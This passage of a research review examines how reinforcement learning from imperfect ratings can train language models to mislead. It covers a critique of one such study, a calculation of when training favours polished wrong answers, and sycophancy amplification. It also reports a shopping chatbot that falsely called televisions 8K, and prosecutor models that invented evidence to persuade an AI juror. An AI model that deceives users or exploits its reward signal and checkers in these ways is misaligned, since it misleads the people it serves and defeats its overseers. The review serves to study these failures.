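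The code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened stories and judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward model never saw the story, so it could judge whether an argument sounded good but not whether the story supported it.

Chandna and colleagues fixed the version that used Arena votes. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched to a newer model that could read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas accuracy in the original experiment had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

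Because the researchers had changed several things at once, they also tested the newer model and instructions with the story again cut short and hidden from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which suggests that the original decline depended on the older model or its instructions.

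They didn't repeat the human study with the repaired model, so nobody knows how often people would have approved the 28% of its answers that were still wrong. They also didn't retrain the model that used judgments of similar arguments, although its reward model had the same blind spot.

For code, Chandna and colleagues made only smaller checks. About a third of the problem descriptions were longer than the 384-token limit, so the model received only part of them. Its programs had the same limit, which may have encouraged dense code that raters found hard to read. They doubt that this explains most of the effect on code, but they didn't retrain a model without the limits.

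### The reply, and what survives

Chandna and colleagues put their findings to Wen and colleagues, who replied that the limits were deliberate. They argued that raters with little time can't check a long reference text either, so a reward model without the story is a fair imitation of them. They added that cutting long texts is common and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it.

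The argument about raters has some merit, since the study's own readers did little better than guessing with the story in front of them. But raters who catch even a few errors give right answers some advantage, and a reward model that cannot see the story has no such basis for preferring right answers. The people whose judgments trained one of the reward models had not read the whole story, but they had software that marked which quotations were genuine. The argument also does not justify hiding most of the story from the model being trained, because a model that cannot find out the answer can only learn to sound right.

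Chandna and colleagues say that the paper doesn't mention these limits. That is slightly unfair, because a table in the paper's appendix lists the reward model's inputs and the story isn't among them. But the table also omits the story from the trained model's inputs, even though that model saw the beginning of it, so a reader could easily have assumed that the story was left out because it was too obvious to list.

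The critique does not undermine the measurements of the raters, who approved more of the trained models' wrong answers while trying at least as hard. But the reading task does not support the claim that this happens under ordinary RLHF, because the model usually lacked the information needed to determine the answer and the reward model always did. The code result is stronger because its training signal imitated how raters checked programs. However, it comes from one small model and ten students, and the reward was a fixed rule rather than a model of human ratings.

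Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general risk. They say models in real products have learned to mislead people, though those models were trained on feedback from users rather than paid raters.

### When training favours the wrong answer

Training on imperfect ratings can therefore make a model either more or less accurate. A simple calculation shows where the balance tips. Suppose a rater compares a right answer with a more polished wrong one. The rater catches the error with probability d and then chooses the right answer. Otherwise, the rater chooses the wrong one with probability q. The wrong answer wins with probability

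(1 − d) × q.

If this is more than one half, the reward model learns to give the wrong answer a higher score. That happens when

d < 1 − 1/(2q).

If raters who miss the error prefer the polished answer 70% of the time, the threshold is 1 − 1/1.4, or about 29%. The table gives the threshold for other values of q.

| Preference for the polished wrong answer when raters miss the error (q) | Training favours the wrong answer if raters catch fewer than |
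|---|---|
| 60% | 17% |
| 70% | 29% |
| 80% | 38% |
| 90% | 44% |
| 100% | 50% |

Raters who catch more than half of the errors will favour the right answer more often than not, however good the wrong one looks. If raters who miss an error prefer the wrong answer 70% of the time (q = 70%), the threshold falls to about 29%. OpenAI's contractors, who caught roughly a quarter of planted bugs, would fall just short of that, although they were reviewing one program at a time rather than comparing two.

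The calculation assumes that a rater who catches an error always rejects the answer, although Google's guidelines let raters forgive minor ones. The calculation also assumes that raters never see an error in the right answer. If they do so with probability f, and judge by polish when they find fault with both answers or neither, the wrong answer wins with probability

(1 − d)f + [(1 − d)(1 − f) + df]q.

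With an f of 10% and a q of 70%, the threshold rises from 29% to about 35%.

Another assumption is that the wrong answer is more polished. If both answers are equally polished, q is 50%, and the right answer wins more often as long as raters catch any errors. A model that can be both right and convincing therefore gains nothing by being wrong. This may be why giving the model the full story made such a difference in Chandna and colleagues' experiment. Wrong answers have the advantage mainly on questions where the model can't find the right answer or can't make it look as good.

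### How training amplifies a small preference

The calculation so far gives only the direction of the change. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) has formulas that also give its size. The paper is about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but the formulas apply to any kind of bad answer.

If raters choose the wrong answer with probability p, the reward model scores it higher than the right one by ln(p/(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below one half. Training then changes the odds of a wrong answer as follows:

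new odds = old odds × e^(β × score gap).

Here β is the strength of the training, or how far developers let the model move from its starting point to earn a higher score. The table shows the result for a model that gets 20% of answers wrong before training, assuming q is 70% and all questions are alike.

| Errors caught (d) | Wrong answer wins | Wrong after weak training (β = 1) | Wrong after strong training (β = 5) |
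|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 30% | 78% |
| 25% | 52.5% | 22% | 29% |
| 30% | 49% | 19% | 17% |
| 50% | 35% | 12% | 1% |

Near the threshold, a small improvement in checking can change training from increasing errors to reducing them. Further from the threshold, strong training turns a moderate preference among raters into a large change in the model. This formula only reweights answers that the model already gives, so training won't introduce a kind of wrong answer that the model never gives.

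In practice, some errors are easier to catch than others. Shapira and colleagues show that whether weak training makes a model more or less accurate depends on the average of ln(p/(1 − p)) over all pairs, where p is the chance that the wrong answer wins. The result can differ from what the average vote would suggest. Suppose 90% of wrong answers contain a subtle error and win 60% of the time, while the other 10% contain a blatant error and win 1% of the time. Wrong answers win 54% of comparisons overall, but the average of ln(p/(1 − p)) is slightly negative, so very weak training makes the model more accurate. With stronger training, at a β of 1, the odds of a wrong answer rise by about 35%, because the model stops making the blatant errors but makes more of the subtle ones.

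These formulas assume unlimited rating data and perfect training. The researchers also tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they compared the scores of 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses got a higher average score. When the researchers generated several responses and kept the one with the highest score, agreement with the user rose on those questions and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. No human raters took part in this test.

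One proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a response endorses a user's false belief. This requires software that reliably detects such endorsements, and Shapira and colleagues warn that the AI may learn to exploit the software's mistakes during training.

The detection rate, d, can also fall during training. Wen and colleagues' raters caught about 70% of the wrong programs the model wrote before training and 52% of those it wrote afterwards. An employer who measures d only on the original model's errors will therefore overestimate it for the trained model. Kirchner and colleagues set a stricter standard for their AI verifier, called soundness. A perfectly sound verifier would reject every wrong solution from any model of the same kind as the one it checks, including a model trained to fool it. No real verifier or person meets this standard. The researchers could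 keep retraining their verifier against new tricks only because they knew the right answers to the arithmetic problems.

### A shopping assistant that knew the facts

Nobody seems to have repeated Wen and colleagues' human study with the repaired setup, but a shopping experiment avoids one of the study's main flaws, which is that the reading model didn't always have the facts it needed. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot to advise customers on products such as televisions. The chatbot always had the facts it needed because it could see each product's features, which the customer couldn't.

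An AI model played the customer during training. It rated one chatbot right after each conversation and the other after learning whether its purchase met its needs. The researchers then recruited 200 people, who each shopped with one of the two chatbots. Participants rated it immediately, then again after learning whether they had bought what they needed. The researchers measured regret by whether buyers chose to return the product.

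| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally at first, but the one trained on immediate ratings had misled many of them. In one example, it told a customer who needed an 8K television that two models were 8K, when none were.

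This fits the calculation, since customers who can't see a product's features have almost no chance of catching a false claim about them. Learning the outcome raises that chance, and training on the later ratings produced a more truthful chatbot. But the ratings used for training came from an AI, and most raters can check something. The training also had little effect on accuracy elsewhere. On a general test for made-up information, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings averaged 0.43, compared with 0.44 for the original model.

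### A stubborn AI juror

A judge who is hard to convince doesn't necessarily check more carefully. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to act as prosecutors in historical London criminal trials. Each model had a list of the real evidence and was rewarded almost entirely for making an AI juror more confident of the defendant's guilt.

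Some jurors started out undecided, while others were sceptical and put the chance of conviction at only 10%. With the sceptical jurors, prosecutors made about one invented claim per trial before training and more than six afterwards. Nearly all of these trials contained an invented claim, compared with 73% of those with undecided jurors. In signal detection terms, the sceptical jurors resemble raters with a stricter threshold but no greater sensitivity.

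The trained prosecutors also became worse at recognising their own inventions as false, so some of these may have come from confusion rather than deliberate deception. Sound arguments could also persuade the jurors, but the reward did not depend on whether an argument was sound. The best results came from combining instructions on acceptable tactics with penalties for misleading ones, but applying those penalties again requires a way to detect misleading tactics.

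### Can people resist a persuasive model?

Two experiments tested how well people resist persuasion by AI models that were not trained against them. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans*, a 2025 experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer people towards right or wrong quiz answers. The model misled more people than human persuaders did, even though the humans were paid to succeed, but most people still avoided the wrong answers.

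People can also know that an assistant is unreliable and still believe it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants talked to an assistant that always argued for the wrong answer. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how often it said incorrect things at 5.6 on average, compared with 3.0 for a helpful assistant. Yet the misleading assistant still succeeded in 61% of the final conversations. Evidently, people could suspect the assistant in general without seeing what was wrong with a particular argument.

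A clearer presentation can help people find subtle errors. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people identified the exact faulty step in an AI's reasoning 66.1% of the time when they read the reasoning as ordinary text and 85.2% of the time when they used an interactive graph. If the same people rated a model during training, they would reward subtle errors less often with the graph than with text, at least until the model learned to make errors that look right in a graph.
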